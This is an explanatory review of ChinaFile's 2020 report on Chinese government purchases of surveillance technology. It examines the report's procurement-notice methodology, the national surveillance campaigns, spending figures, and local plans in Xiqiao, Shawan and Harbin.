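# "State of Surveillance": ChinaFile's 2020 report on Chinese government purchases of surveillance technology

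## What the report is and the background it assumes

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* is an investigation into the surveillance equipment and services that Chinese government and Communist Party offices set out to buy between 2004 and May 2020. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg wrote it with research help from Iris Zhang and Shen Lu, and the online magazine ChinaFile published it on 30 October 2020. It draws on some 76,000 procurement notices, the public announcements in which an office lists goods or services that it wants to buy, is buying or has bought. Batke and Ohlberg concluded that officials in nearly every part of China were buying surveillance technology and that the resulting systems connected poorly with one another. They wrote that China's leaders had not built a panopticon, meaning a system able to track anyone, anywhere, at any time.

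"State of Surveillance" draws on procurement notices, expert interviews and further research because first-hand reporting in China was too difficult at the time, according to ChinaFile's methodology note. Chinese offices post the notices on a government website, the Chinese Government Procurement Network, so that companies can bid. Some notices come with a supplemental document, such as a technical specification or a feasibility study. A few of these documents run to hundreds of pages and explain why officials want the equipment.

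An ordinary notice is evidence of what an office asked for. An awarded bid notice, which announces the company that won the contract, is evidence of what the office bought. Neither is evidence that workers installed the technology or that it worked. Batke and Ohlberg concede in the main article that even a completed purchase is an unreliable guide to what officials install or how well they use it.

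### The publisher and the authors

ChinaFile is an English-language magazine about China. The Asia Society, a US non-profit, publishes it through its Center on U.S.-China Relations. Orville Schell, the Center's director, conceived the magazine. When it launched, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that it was meant to fill gaps in coverage left by shrinking foreign bureaus. ChinaFile sells no advertising and relies on grants and individual donations. It says the Arthur Ross Foundation provided its start-up funding, and it gives further details of its funders on request.

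Batke joined ChinaFile in 2017 as a writer and editor. She had previously spent eight years as a research analyst at the US State Department, working on Chinese social issues, including developments in Tibet and Xinjiang, according to *Jessica Batke*, her profile at the Global Public Policy Institute. She left ChinaFile's staff in 2025 and is now a senior fellow there and a non-resident fellow at the institute. Her later work has shifted from surveillance to censorship. She and the computer scientist Laura Edelson wrote *The Locknet*, a study of how China controls its internet, and in June 2026 they published a ChinaFile feature on leaked documents about the crackdown on VPNs, which people use to get around the censors.

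ChinaFile's biography lists Ohlberg as a Berlin-based senior fellow in the Asia Program of the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank, and a former analyst at another think tank, the Mercator Institute for China Studies. She also co-wrote *Hidden Hand* (2020), a book about the Chinese Communist Party's influence abroad. According to GMF, she now works in its Indo-Pacific Program and leads the Stockholm China Forum.

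The two had already used documents in this way for their February 2020 ChinaFile story about Promega, an American biotechnology company whose DNA analysis equipment had gone to security officials in Xinjiang.

### Six questions, one feature and its companions

Most foreign reporting on Chinese surveillance had concentrated on Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities monitor Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities intensively. Far less was known about the rest of the country. The main feature in ChinaFile therefore sets out six questions:

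1. How far is Xinjiang a model for the rest of China?
2. Whom are local governments elsewhere trying to track?
3. Why do they think such surveillance is necessary?
4. How much does the application of national plans vary from place to place?
5. What does it cost local governments?
6. How well do any of the systems work?

Procurement documents are much more useful for some of these questions than for others. Officials often name their targets in them, including the "key persons" the authorities single out for monitoring, such as petitioners (people who take grievances to higher authorities), former prisoners and drug users. Many notices also list prices. The sixth question is the hardest to answer from these documents, because an office buying software has no reason to record whether the software later worked.

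The feature examines three places: Xiqiao, a township in the southern province of Guangdong; Shawan, a county in Xinjiang; and Xiangfang, a district of the north-eastern city of Harbin. Batke and Ohlberg chose them because their supplemental documents were unusually detailed, so they are illustrations, not a representative sample. The feature also includes interviews with seven outside experts, among them Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, Charles Rollet of the video surveillance research site IPVM and Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. None of the seven is an official or a resident of the three places.

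Much of the detail is in four companion pieces, one of which is the methodology note. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* compares surveillance purchases in seven localities with what local bureaus spent on policing, education and other work. It mistakenly converts 3.1 billion renminbi of central funding to 463,000 US dollars instead of about 463 million. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes the equipment and names manufacturers such as Hikvision and Dahua. It warns that these names seldom appear in the initial notices because the contracts usually go to intermediaries. The fourth piece covers the agencies involved and the national campaigns behind the purchases.

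ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* summarizes the feature on a single page, under five headings, for readers with little time. The summary is fair, but it is more confident than the feature in at least one place. It omits the "perhaps" from the feature's claim that the Chinese government has "perhaps the most agile, invasive, and omnipresent surveillance capabilities in the world".

The lead image is *Surveillance Camera*, a 2010 work by the artist Ai Weiwei.

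### What a reader can check

ChinaFile posted two of the underlying documents, the Xiqiao and Harbin plans, in Chinese on publication day. It posted the third, the Shawan feasibility study, on 30 December 2020, together with a second feature about surveillance in a small Xinjiang town. For the two months in between, outsiders could not compare the report's account of Shawan with its source.

ChinaFile's *Xiqiao Township's Hierarchy of Human Needs* provides an English translation of an excerpt from the Xiqiao notice, with the original Chinese underneath. The translation is close but not word for word. The English lists "violence, robbery, arson" as products of human interaction, but the first Chinese term is *dajia*, which ordinarily means brawling, so the officials' worry sounds a little more mundane in the original.

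ChinaFile does not host the full set of notices. It hosts only six procurement documents, and three of those concern other subjects: opinion monitoring by a Beijing court, and books and flagpoles for religious sites in the Ningxia region. The "additional data" that accompany the report are *Official PRC Place Names*, downloadable lists of China's administrative divisions compiled to sort notices by location. As late as June 2022, Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* that ChinaFile had shared its collection of bidding documents exclusively with the New York Times.

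ChinaFile did not release the dataset, so outside readers can check its interpretation of the three local plans but can't rerun its national counts. In its methodology note, ChinaFile describes the keyword search behind those counts and includes a glossary of selected terms, but not the complete keyword list. Repeating the search would mean collecting the procurement notices again from web pages that, according to Qian and colleagues, the authorities often take down quickly and without warning.

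### Who runs surveillance in China

No single agency runs surveillance in China. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes two parallel hierarchies, one of the state and one of the Party, and the Party's ranks higher.

The police are the main actor on the state side. Local forces, called Public Security Bureaus, report through several levels to the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing, which often leads the national surveillance programmes. The ministry answers to a Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which also oversees prosecutors and courts. Local Political and Legal Affairs Commissions likewise supervise the local police.

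Two more central Party bodies were important until 2018, when a reorganisation dissolved them and gave their duties to the Political and Legal Affairs Commission. One, dating from 1991, handled "comprehensive management", the official term for coordinating public order across agencies. The other, from 1998, handled "stability maintenance", the prevention of protest and unrest. Local offices still use these terms and often combine several functions. For example, the office behind the Xiqiao plan is the township's Comprehensive Management, Petitioning, and Stability Maintenance Office, which is part of the Party.

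The urban management bureaus, or *chengguan*, work under the housing ministry as a kind of unarmed auxiliary police. Keeping order on the streets regularly brings them into conflict with pushcart vendors and other marginalized people.

ChinaFile sorted roughly 22,000 awarded bid notices by the words in each purchaser's name, with this result:

| Purchaser | Side | Share of awarded bid notices |
|---|---|---|
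| Name includes "public security" (police) | State | about 65% |
| Name includes "people's government" | State | about 16% |
| Urban management | State | about 6% |
| Political and Legal Affairs Commissions | Party | about 7% |
| Name includes "stability maintenance", "comprehensive management" or "petitioning" | Party | 3% |
| Name includes only "Communist Party" | Party | under 1% |
| None of these | Unclassified | 2% |

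The police were the main buyers, as one would expect, but Party offices bought equipment in their own name in about a tenth of the contracts. The table shows shares of the security bureaucracy's purchases, not of the whole Chinese state's, because Batke and Ohlberg searched only for purchasers whose job includes monitoring the public, plus the state and Party offices above them. A school or transport authority that bought its own cameras would not appear.

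### Four national campaigns

Beijing tends to make policy through campaigns. It announces a goal, local governments scramble to meet it, and then the next campaign begins. Four of these campaigns appear repeatedly in the notices.

The Safe Cities programme began in 2003 and started the nationwide push for video surveillance. According to *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson, 2020), its remit included disaster warnings and traffic management as well as public security, and 22 provinces and 21 cities were in the programme by 2005.

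Project Skynet followed in 2005 with a narrower purpose. Its network of cameras in public places would watch major districts, streets and schools around the clock and smaller streets at set times. ChinaFile reports 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities. Peterson gives the same figures for 2018 and qualifies them with "purportedly", so they describe what the authorities said the programme had become after 13 years, not its original design. ChinaFile describes the Ministry of Public Security as the sole overseer of both Safe Cities and Skynet, whereas Peterson names the science ministry as a co-founder of Safe Cities and the industry ministry as a co-founder of Skynet.

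Smart Cities, which began in 2012, added networked sensors and data analysis. Much of it resembles "smart city" schemes in other countries, which use data on residents' movements for purposes such as redirecting traffic. In China, the authorities also use this data for policing and political control, so local governments request "smart policing" as well as "smart comprehensive management" in their notices.

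All three campaigns concentrated on urban areas. Project Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, extended coverage to the countryside and tried to link rural and urban cameras. Nine state and Party bodies issued its founding policy. Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015), the state news agency's English report, led with fighting crime and improving public services. The policy, as the ChinaFile feature quotes it, also mentions "safeguarding national security and social stability". The policy's deadline for covering every key public space was the end of 2020, two months after the ChinaFile report came out.

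The name Sharp Eyes comes from a Communist Party slogan, "the people have sharp eyes", which China Digital Times' *Sharper Eyes* traces to the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities encouraged citizens to inform on neighbours and relatives. Parts of the project revived that idea. Peterson reports that in Linyi, the Shandong city where Sharp Eyes originated, upgraded cable boxes let residents watch surveillance feeds on their televisions and report crimes with the remote control.

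"Full coverage" is an inexact target because localities define it for themselves. Shishan, a township near Xiqiao, treated 30 cameras per square kilometre as 30 percent coverage. At that rate, full coverage of the township would require more than 33,000 cameras, compared with the 30,000 that Chicago's government ran in 2018.

The campaigns overlapped in practice. Some notices cite two of them, and Skynet and Sharp Eyes notices list similar equipment. Batke and Ohlberg infer that local officials treated the whole series as one continuing project. That seems right, so spending filed under a single campaign's name understates what a locality spent on surveillance.

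### Grid management

Local authorities already had workers monitoring residents before they installed cameras. Under a system called grid management, they divide a city or county into small units, such as a neighbourhood or an apartment compound, and assign government workers to monitor the residents of each and report anything noteworthy. The workers also pass on complaints and problems with public services. The ChinaFile feature quotes a former mayor of Guangzhou, who estimated that a worker responsible for 200 families could learn the basic facts about each within about three months.

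Batke and Ohlberg call this the low-tech foundation of the newer systems and use it to explain why so many notices specify cameras that can spot outsiders. An official who is supposed to know everyone in the grid will want an alert when an unfamiliar car drives in.

Sources disagree about how well the grids work. Peterson judged in 2020 that Sharp Eyes had mostly succeeded in establishing them. According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, there are more than one million grids on paper, typically with about 1,000 residents each, but only wealthy cities seem to have made real progress. Many localities just relabelled their existing neighbourhood and village committees. *The grid management system in contemporary China* (Mittelstaedt, 2021) also describes the grids as an extension of older structures of local government.

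The closest study is *Can Grid Governance Fix the Party-state's Broken Windows?* (2022), which draws on four months of participant observation and extensive interviews with grid personnel in one southern Chinese city. It found that the system there had drifted from its original purpose of social control. China has a million grids, so this finding may not hold elsewhere, but it is direct evidence of practice, which the procurement notices lack. The central leadership remains interested in the system. MERICS (2025) found that enormous resources were still going into grassroots surveillance, with grid management among its main frameworks.

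## What procurement notices can and cannot prove

### How ChinaFile built the dataset

The report draws on the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a website with notices from as early as 2001. Each stage of a purchase has its own page, from the first announcement to the name of the winner. ChinaFile explains that companies act as middlemen, running the bidding for government offices, posting the notices and writing the attachments. The passages about threats and social control in the supplemental documents may therefore come from a company's template, although the office still put its name to them. Identical wording in two counties may mean only that both hired the same company.

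Batke and Ohlberg searched the site with two lists of keywords. One covered surveillance of public spaces, from devices ("facial recognition camera") to campaigns such as Project Sharp Eyes. The other covered the police and other offices whose purchases they wanted to count. To be included, a notice had to contain a term from each list, and the purchaser term had to be in the field for the purchaser's name. Without the rule about the field, a hospital's purchase of cameras would have been included if the notice mentioned the police.

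The search produced 76,375 notices, dated from 29 June 2004 to 19 May 2020. ChinaFile found supplemental documents for about 7,000 of them, or 9 percent, and assumes that it missed others. Only several hundred notices, around 1 percent of the dataset, explain the reasons for a purchase at any length. ChinaFile argues that because most notices are too brief to give reasons, a phrase that appears in few documents may still reflect a common view. That is fair, but the same brevity means that the dataset can't show how common the view is.

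Batke and Ohlberg extracted 22,061 awarded bid notices from the full set. One purchase can generate several notices, and an award notice may be missing because the purchase fell through, the office never announced the winner, or officials removed the page. The difference between the two totals therefore does not show how many purchases failed.

Two computer programs then added places and prices. One compared the notices' titles and purchasers' names with a list of official place names as of 2019, down to the village level. The other searched each notice for a sum of money and sometimes failed to find it. ChinaFile gives no error rate for either program.

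### From request to working use

Each step on the way to a working surveillance system needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it | What the dataset contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Initial or modified notice, supplemental document | 76,375 notices of all kinds |
| Award | Awarded bid notice, signed contract | 22,061 awarded bid notices |
| Installation | Acceptance inspection, site visit | Nothing systematic |
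| Working use | Operating records, independent tests, testimony | Nothing systematic |

Some supplemental documents list cameras already in place, usually to justify buying more. Chinese government offices also inspect what they have bought, but the public rarely sees the results. The Ministry of Finance's 2015 notice on publishing procurement information, *财政部关于做好政府采购信息公开工作的通知*, requires offices to post inspection results only for services provided to the public. A police camera network is not obviously such a service.

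On 29 July 2021, officials in Henan province published a tender for a system with 3,000 facial recognition cameras that would compile files on journalists, international students and other "suspicious people". On 17 September they awarded the contract, worth 5 million renminbi, to the technology company Neusoft, which had two months from signing to finish the system. Reuters based its account on these documents, and The Japan Times (2021) carried the story. The documents establish the request, the award and the deadline. Reuters could not find out whether the system was operating, according to *Henan Province Security Authorities Commission System for Identifying and Surveilling Journalists*, a summary of the story by CCAS, an Indian research centre.

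Reporters can sometimes check what happened after a notice by asking the people involved. Police in Fuzhou wanted a camera in the lobby of a Days Inn, as part of a push to put facial recognition inside private premises. The front desk manager told Qian and colleagues that the camera there had no facial recognition and sent no video to the police. The Fuzhou police also demanded access to cameras in a Sheraton. Its parent company, Marriott, confirmed that the local government had requested footage in 2019 and said it followed local regulations. Neither answer settles whether the police had access to the cameras, because a desk manager may not know where a camera's feed goes and Marriott did not confirm a live connection.

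It is even harder to judge how well the equipment works. ChinaFile reports that one buyer in Liaoning province asked for equipment that could recognise more than a hundred makes of car with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night, but these requirements don't show how well any equipment performed. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that companies bidding for such work probably exaggerate what their products can do. Even an arrest may reveal little about the technology. When police found the civil rights advocate Xu Zhiyong in February 2020, after he had spent almost two months in hiding without a mobile phone, outsiders could not tell whether facial recognition had helped.

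The best evidence that the purchases had an effect comes from economists who used the Finance Ministry's procurement database differently. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition firms and identified 28,023 public security contracts. They then tested whether such purchases reduced unrest. Simply comparing places would mislead, because police buy more of this technology where they expect trouble, so the economists studied weather that tends to bring on unrest. Such weather had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures (the level between province and county) whose police and other security agencies had already bought more facial recognition AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

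Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people after buying the technology and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. These are average effects, and the data on unrest come from news reports, so the study isn't evidence about any particular system, but its findings make it unlikely that most of the equipment went unused.

### What the dataset misses

ChinaFile could collect only what offices had posted and not yet taken down. Some of the gaps are lawful. A Chinese Ministry of Finance regulation, *政府采购信息公告管理办法*, in force from September 2004, exempts state secrets and suppliers' commercial secrets from publication. The ministry's 2015 notice also lets offices withhold the secret parts of contracts. It sets announcement periods of only five working days for a tender and one for an award, and does not specify how long a page must stay up afterwards.

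Other notices may have appeared only on the procurement sites that China's provinces run. Since 2015, provinces have had to forward local projects to the central site automatically only if the budget is 5 million renminbi or more. ChinaFile's *Methodology* for *Message Control*, Batke and Ohlberg's companion investigation of online opinion monitoring, says that project's main dataset leaves out the provincial sites. The methodology note for "State of Surveillance" mentions only the central site, so its dataset probably leaves them out too.

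The provincial sites are large. Guizhou's alone posted 65,956 items in 2019, according to the annual website return of the Guizhou Provincial Department of Finance (*政府网站工作年度报表*), though most presumably had nothing to do with surveillance. *政府采购信息发布管理办法* (2019), issued by China's Ministry of Finance, required local offices to publish on the provincial sites from March 2020, which affects the last eleven weeks of ChinaFile's data.

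The most serious gap is in Xinjiang, which accounts for only 176 of the 76,375 notices, or 0.2 percent. Nearly 2 percent of China's population lives there, and its surveillance build-up in those years was especially extensive. ChinaFile suspects that officials deleted notices after journalists wrote about them, or never posted them. Official budgets also suggest that purchases are missing. In 2022, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent, on average, over three times as much per person on internal security as the other provinces did. A count of purchases by county would also leave out those made by Xinjiang's regional government, which Beraja and colleagues found had issued almost 40 percent of the region's public security AI contracts.

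The dataset therefore can't show whether Xinjiang bought more or less than other regions. Comparisons among the other provinces also need care, since some post their notices more diligently than others, as ChinaFile acknowledges.

### What it counts by mistake

Repeated notices and ambiguous words cause overcounting. A purchase with an announcement, a modification and an award appears three times in the full dataset. ChinaFile tried to remove such repeats from the smaller set of awards but thinks a few may remain.

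The most troublesome keyword is *ping'an*, which is part of the Chinese name for the Safe Cities campaign. It is also an ordinary word for "peaceful" and appears in many place names, so the dataset could include a notice for office furniture bought by a police station in a town called Ping'an. Batke and Ohlberg kept the term because dropping it would have lost many relevant notices. They say they were "often" able to use narrower searches for the figures they published, but they do not specify which figures.

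### Testing the national counts

The most dramatic figure ChinaFile reports, a nearly 1,900 percent increase in surveillance notices from 2010 to 2019, is also the least reliable. It counts notices rather than purchases, and the number of notices depends partly on how much offices were posting about everything else. ChinaFile recognizes this when it links a dip in surveillance notices around the start of 2020 to a fall in all notices on the site, which it attributes partly to COVID-19. But it describes no such adjustment for the preceding decade of growth, and it gives no yearly totals from which a reader could make one.

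The publication rules also changed in 2015. The ministry's notice that year introduced automatic forwarding of larger local projects, required offices to post contracts within two working days of signing, and gave them until the end of October to post any they had missed since March. These changes could have raised the number of notices even if the government bought no more cameras than before.

The growth was probably still real. The value of all government procurement in China rose a little more than fourfold between 2010 and 2018, from roughly 0.84 trillion renminbi to 3.6 trillion. If the total number of notices rose at the same rate, the share concerning surveillance would still have grown more than fourfold. This is only a rough check, because the number of notices may not have risen at the same rate as the value of procurement. Beraja and colleagues, who counted contracts instead of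 notices, also found that public security agencies' purchases from facial recognition firms rose steadily from 2013.

The count of counties is much more reliable than a count of notices. Authorities in at least 998 counties, about a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. A county needs only one genuine award to be included, so repeat notices don't inflate the figure and missing ones can only lower it. A false match on a place name could raise it. The count shows how widely the buying had spread, but a county that bought ten cameras counts the same as one that bought thousands.

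To track purchases of facial recognition, ChinaFile counted awarded bid notices containing the phrase "human face". It found one in 2009, about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. Because these are awards, they are better evidence of buying than the overall growth figure. But the count depends on wording, so it would miss an office that bought suitable cameras under a brief description, or one that wrote only of "portraits", the term in the name of Xiqiao's network. One notice may also cover five cameras or several hundred. ChinaFile adds that local governments were still buying fewer cameras designed for facial recognition than other cameras, although software can analyse faces from any camera with a sharp enough picture.

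Police account for about 65 percent of the awards in ChinaFile's data, but not necessarily 65 percent of the spending. A Party commission's citywide platform and a police station's dozen cameras each count as one award. More than 8,500 offices appear among the 22,061 awards, an average of fewer than three per office over 16 years.

### What the spending totals measure

ChinaFile counts 14.3 billion renminbi (about 2.1 billion US dollars) in purchases whose notices mention Project Sharp Eyes, and 8.6 billion renminbi for facial recognition technology. Some facial recognition notices also mention Sharp Eyes, so adding the two totals would count those purchases twice.

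The report describes this money as spent, but contract values show what offices agreed to pay, and the methodology note refers to the amount "budgeted for each notice". The contracts also cover more than cameras. Xiqiao's purchase, for example, included poles, lights and fibre-optic cable rental. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) is one of the works that leave out these distinctions, giving the 2.1 billion dollars as the sum that Chinese governments spent on surveillance cameras.

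The Sharp Eyes total is plausible. Under China's five-year plan for video surveillance, 250 model cities were expected to put 10 billion renminbi into the project between 2016 and 2020, and ChinaFile's total also includes other places. The total is more likely too low than too high because it leaves out missing notices and notices whose price the software could not extract.

Some prices are misleading even when the software reads them correctly. The notice for Shawan county in Xinjiang lists a budget of zero, but its supplemental documents give the project's cost as 105.1 million renminbi, to be funded through a public-private partnership. The county has a little over 200,000 people, so the cost is about 500 renminbi per resident.

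### Zhoukou and Fengtai

ChinaFile took more care with the seven localities whose purchases it compared with local budgets. It counted only notices with a surveillance keyword in the title, replaced *ping'an* with five narrower terms, and read documents individually when the software found no price. It also chose places with at least 50 notices and nearly complete prices. The local figures are therefore more reliable than the national totals, but the seven places are not a representative sample.

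Zhoukou, a city in Henan, and Fengtai, a district of Beijing, show how much the conclusions depend on what is compared. The figures are for 2018, and the amounts per resident are calculated from ChinaFile's rounded population figures.

| | Zhoukou | Fengtai |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 11 million | About 2 million |
| Surveillance purchases | 270 million renminbi | 127 million renminbi |
| Purchases per resident | About 25 renminbi | About 64 renminbi |
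| Education figure used for comparison | Slightly over 270 million renminbi | Nearly 6 billion renminbi |
| Education per resident | About 25 renminbi | About 3,000 renminbi |

Zhoukou spent more than twice as much as Fengtai in total, but Fengtai spent about two and a half times as much per resident. ChinaFile calls Fengtai's total relatively small and offers three possible reasons: Beijing may already have had its cameras, officials there may have withheld sensitive notices, or the district may have spent less because it has fewer people. The smaller population accounts for the lower total, since Fengtai spent more per resident than Zhoukou.

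ChinaFile claims that Zhoukou's surveillance purchases nearly equalled its education budget and were 2.5 times its allocation for environmental protection. The education comparison looks unreliable. It would mean that Zhoukou spent 25 renminbi per resident on education in a year when Fengtai spent 3,000, and a difference in wealth is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Zhoukou figure probably covers only the city education bureau's own budget, while the counties below it pay for most schools. If the surveillance total includes the counties' purchases, ChinaFile is comparing surveillance spending across the whole city with the budget of a single bureau.

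In Fengtai, surveillance purchases equaled about 6 percent of the nearly 2 billion renminbi that the district's police spent that year. ChinaFile could not establish whether police budgets already included the equipment, so this figure compares the size of two amounts and should not be read as a share of police spending. The same caution applies to its finding that surveillance purchases in some places reached the equivalent of half of public security spending in a given year.

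### Surveillance in the security budget

ChinaFile's Sharp Eyes total is small compared with China's official spending on internal security, which covers the police, courts, prosecutors and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. That spending doubled from 711 billion renminbi in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, and exceeded a trillion a year between 2016 and 2020. The Sharp Eyes total averages a little over 3 billion a year, or at most about 0.3 percent of that. If Batke and Ohlberg found only a tenth of the contracts, the campaign would still have amounted to about 3 percent.

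The comparison is inexact because ChinaFile counts purchases by the Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commissions, which the official total leaves out. But it suggests that equipment was a small part of China's spending on internal security, and that a locality could expand its camera network many times over with little visible effect on the national figures.

Internal security's share of all government spending barely changed during the surveillance build-up, from 5.6 percent in 2012 to 5.5 percent in 2022. The police's share of internal security spending rose from 50 to 57 percent over the same period. Provincial and local governments paid for 86 percent of internal security in 2022, up from 83 percent in 2012. This fits ChinaFile's account, in which Beijing sets targets and leaves local governments to find most of the money.

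## What the documents say about local plans, fragmentation and Xinjiang

Local governments also have a lot of freedom in what they buy, so the plans from Xiqiao, Shawan and Harbin differ, though all three cite or resemble national programmes.

### Xiqiao: cameras arranged by daily needs

Xiqiao is a township of roughly 300,000 people in the city of Foshan. ChinaFile found that township officials bought surveillance equipment at least six times between 2006 and 2019, aiming to install at least 1,400 cameras. The 2019 purchase was for 300 facial recognition cameras. One planning document promised a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people".

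The planners chose sites for those 300 cameras by asking what people need. They listed four basic needs (clothing, food, housing and transport) and five "quality-of-life" needs (culture and education, entertainment, healthcare, finance and travel). Each need takes people to certain places. Clothing leads to shopping malls, for example, and finance to banks and pawn shops. ChinaFile's translation shows how the planners then ranked these places by the way people move through them:

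- **Core points** are security checkpoints at stations, ports and airports. People queue there, so a camera can photograph one face at a time, and officials can tell who is still in the city.
- **Key points** are the entrances and walkways of places such as malls, hotels, hospitals and schools. Crowds make faces harder to capture, but the images reveal people's movements within the city.
- **Auxiliary areas** are pavements, crossings and the entrances to scenic spots, where cameras fill in the gaps.

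Under this scheme, the police would have about ten chances to photograph the face of a tourist climbing Mount Xiqiao, the last beside a giant statue of the goddess Guanyin at the summit.

The plan refers throughout to a "city" and lists airports and subway stations, although Xiqiao is a township, so a contractor probably adapted a standard text. Officials in the neighbouring district of Shunde proposed a similar network in 2018 and wrote that national and provincial guidance had helped determine where the cameras went. The hierarchy of needs is therefore better evidence of a doctrine circulating among police and contractors than of what Xiqiao's own officials think.

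Other places wanted far fewer of these cameras. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition: three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

### Shawan: a county divided into circles and spots

Shawan is a sparsely populated county in northern Xinjiang. Nearly two-thirds of its residents are Han, China's majority group, while 18 percent are Kazakh and only 5 percent are Uyghur. Even so, its 2017 feasibility study discusses separatism, terrorism and religious extremism at length.

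The county had 484 cameras at the time, feeding several separate systems. The planners thought this was too few to meet the 2015 national policy and proposed a network of 4,791. Only 70 of these would have facial recognition, and 50 of the 70 would go in mosques.

They divided the county into circles, blocks, grids, lines and spots. A circle is a ring of checkpoints covering every road, station and airport through which people can enter or leave an area. Blocks, which contain the smaller grids, are administrative units or areas that rivers and mountains make easy to seal off. Lines are main highways, with a camera checkpoint every 3 kilometres in the main urban areas and every 15 in the countryside. Spots are sensitive places such as government offices, military posts and sites where crowds gather.

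The police also wanted a "societal resource integration platform" that would send them video from cameras run by hotels, internet cafes, petrol stations, schools and shops. Charles Rollet of IPVM told ChinaFile that American police mostly ask for private footage after a crime, though some private cameras feed directly to them.

The best evidence of what happened next comes from Shawan. In ChinaFile's follow-up of December 2020, the anthropologist Darren Byler reports that the police awarded the construction contract to a Shenzhen company in December 2017. The police also agreed to pay the company 17.7 million renminbi a year for ten years of maintenance, which in total would cost more than the 105 million renminbi for construction.

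Byler concluded from state media reports and later notices that the police had put significant parts of the system into operation. The feasibility study called for 77 "convenience police stations", small street posts where staff watch screens and check passers-by, but local reports and job advertisements suggest there were 42 in 2017. Two years later, the police were still trying to "debug" the system so that checkpoints would recognise every legal resident without a manual check.

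### Harbin: software to predict terrorists

In 2017 the Public Security Bureau of Xiangfang, a district of Harbin, sought software that would combine many kinds of records about individuals. ChinaFile describes five modules:

- **Key person control** analyses a target's phone data, rail tickets and hotel stays.
- **Fund analysis** uses bank card numbers and transactions to reconstruct a person's international financial dealings.
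- **Trajectory analysis** maps a target's daily travel so that officers can spot "abnormalities" and intervene early.
- **Multivariate analysis** links people who stayed at the same hotel, used the same internet cafe or took the same plane.
- **Terrorist and violent person prediction** learns from old case files and then classifies "all people" by their potential for terrorism or bombings.

The prediction module is a form of predictive policing, which has many critics in countries that have tried it. ChinaFile cites a 2016 American Civil Liberties Union report, which argued that crime statistics mostly record what the police respond to and encounter. The output of software trained on such data reflects where officers have been looking as well as where crime occurs. Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer at the University of Essex, adds that these programs assess people by stereotype. People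 who do not know what might make them a target also grow cautious about everything they do.

Predicting terrorism is harder still, because terrorists are rare. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless people would flag about 10,000 in every million residents. ChinaFile treats the Harbin modules as a wish list and offers no evidence that the prediction software ever worked.

### Key persons, blacklists and phones

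Police and Party offices across China use the category "key persons" but define it differently. The political scientist Jennifer Pan describes key persons as "would-be protesters and would-be dissidents". A Party commission in Gansu included former prisoners, drug users, petitioners, people with serious mental disorders and "key youths". Party officials in a Guangxi district also focused on released prisoners and drug users, along with the elderly, the disabled, veterans and women of childbearing age. Pan's definition fits petitioners better than it fits the elderly, and some offices evidently wanted to keep track of anyone who might need their attention, whether for welfare or for control.

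Police look for key persons on the street by connecting facial recognition cameras to blacklists, sets of photographs that the software compares with passing faces. Police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, wanted up to five blacklists, each with its own type of alarm, and software that could recognize people wearing wigs or fake moustaches. In July 2019 the Political and Legal Affairs Commission of Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, bought a system that could hold up to 999 blacklists.

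Some offices also wanted to detect people who were not on any list. Two Gansu counties, using identical wording, asked for software that would give everyone on camera a daily risk score. Entering an area for the first time, or entering and not leaving, would count against a person.

WiFi sniffers intercept identifying data from nearby phones, such as a hardware address or part of a phone number. Software can then match a phone to a face that a camera recorded at the same place and time. Offices in Guangdong, Guangxi, Shaanxi, Gansu, Fujian, Beijing and elsewhere sought the sniffers. In one notice, Fujian authorities also asked for people's account details on WeChat, QQ and the shopping site Taobao. Authorities in Guangxi and Guangdong wanted browsing histories. ChinaFile considers collecting such data feasible on some phones because many Chinese apps and browsers used weak encryption or none.

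### The argument that China has no panopticon

These requests could give the impression of a state that sees everything. Batke and Ohlberg argue against that conclusion in four steps:

1. More than 8,500 offices buy separately, and local governments contract for their systems one by one.
2. Their databases are not all linked. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches alone have at least six, and even an advanced tracking system may lose its target at a county line.
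3. The central authorities admitted the problem. In the 2015 policy they complained of inadequate planning and "unstandardized networking and sharing".
4. Local offices were still paying for integration years later. Awards that mention video sharing or shared platforms rose every year through 2019, when Beijing sought a platform for some 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments.

Gaps like these do mean that the system is not a panopticon, but the argument does not show how large they are. Thousands of buyers can build compatible systems if they all follow the same standard. The purchase of an integration platform is evidence that systems are fragmented, but also of progress in connecting them.

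Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes a similar objection in the ChinaFile feature. She accepts that there is "a bit of chaos" but also sees "a lot of standardization", and she thinks China specialists overestimate the technical difficulty. She points to alliances in which companies agree on common standards.

Good evidence supports her view. According to China Trade News (2012), a national standard for connecting surveillance video, GB/T 28181, took effect in June 2012. A company executive told the paper that the first round of Safe Cities projects had no standard to follow. By 2018, Nanjing's technical rules for Sharp Eyes even specified how to number cameras and label their images. Later buyers also sought software that sorts surveillance data by individual. Taipei Times (2022) carried a Reuters analysis of 50 tenders for this "one person, one file" software.

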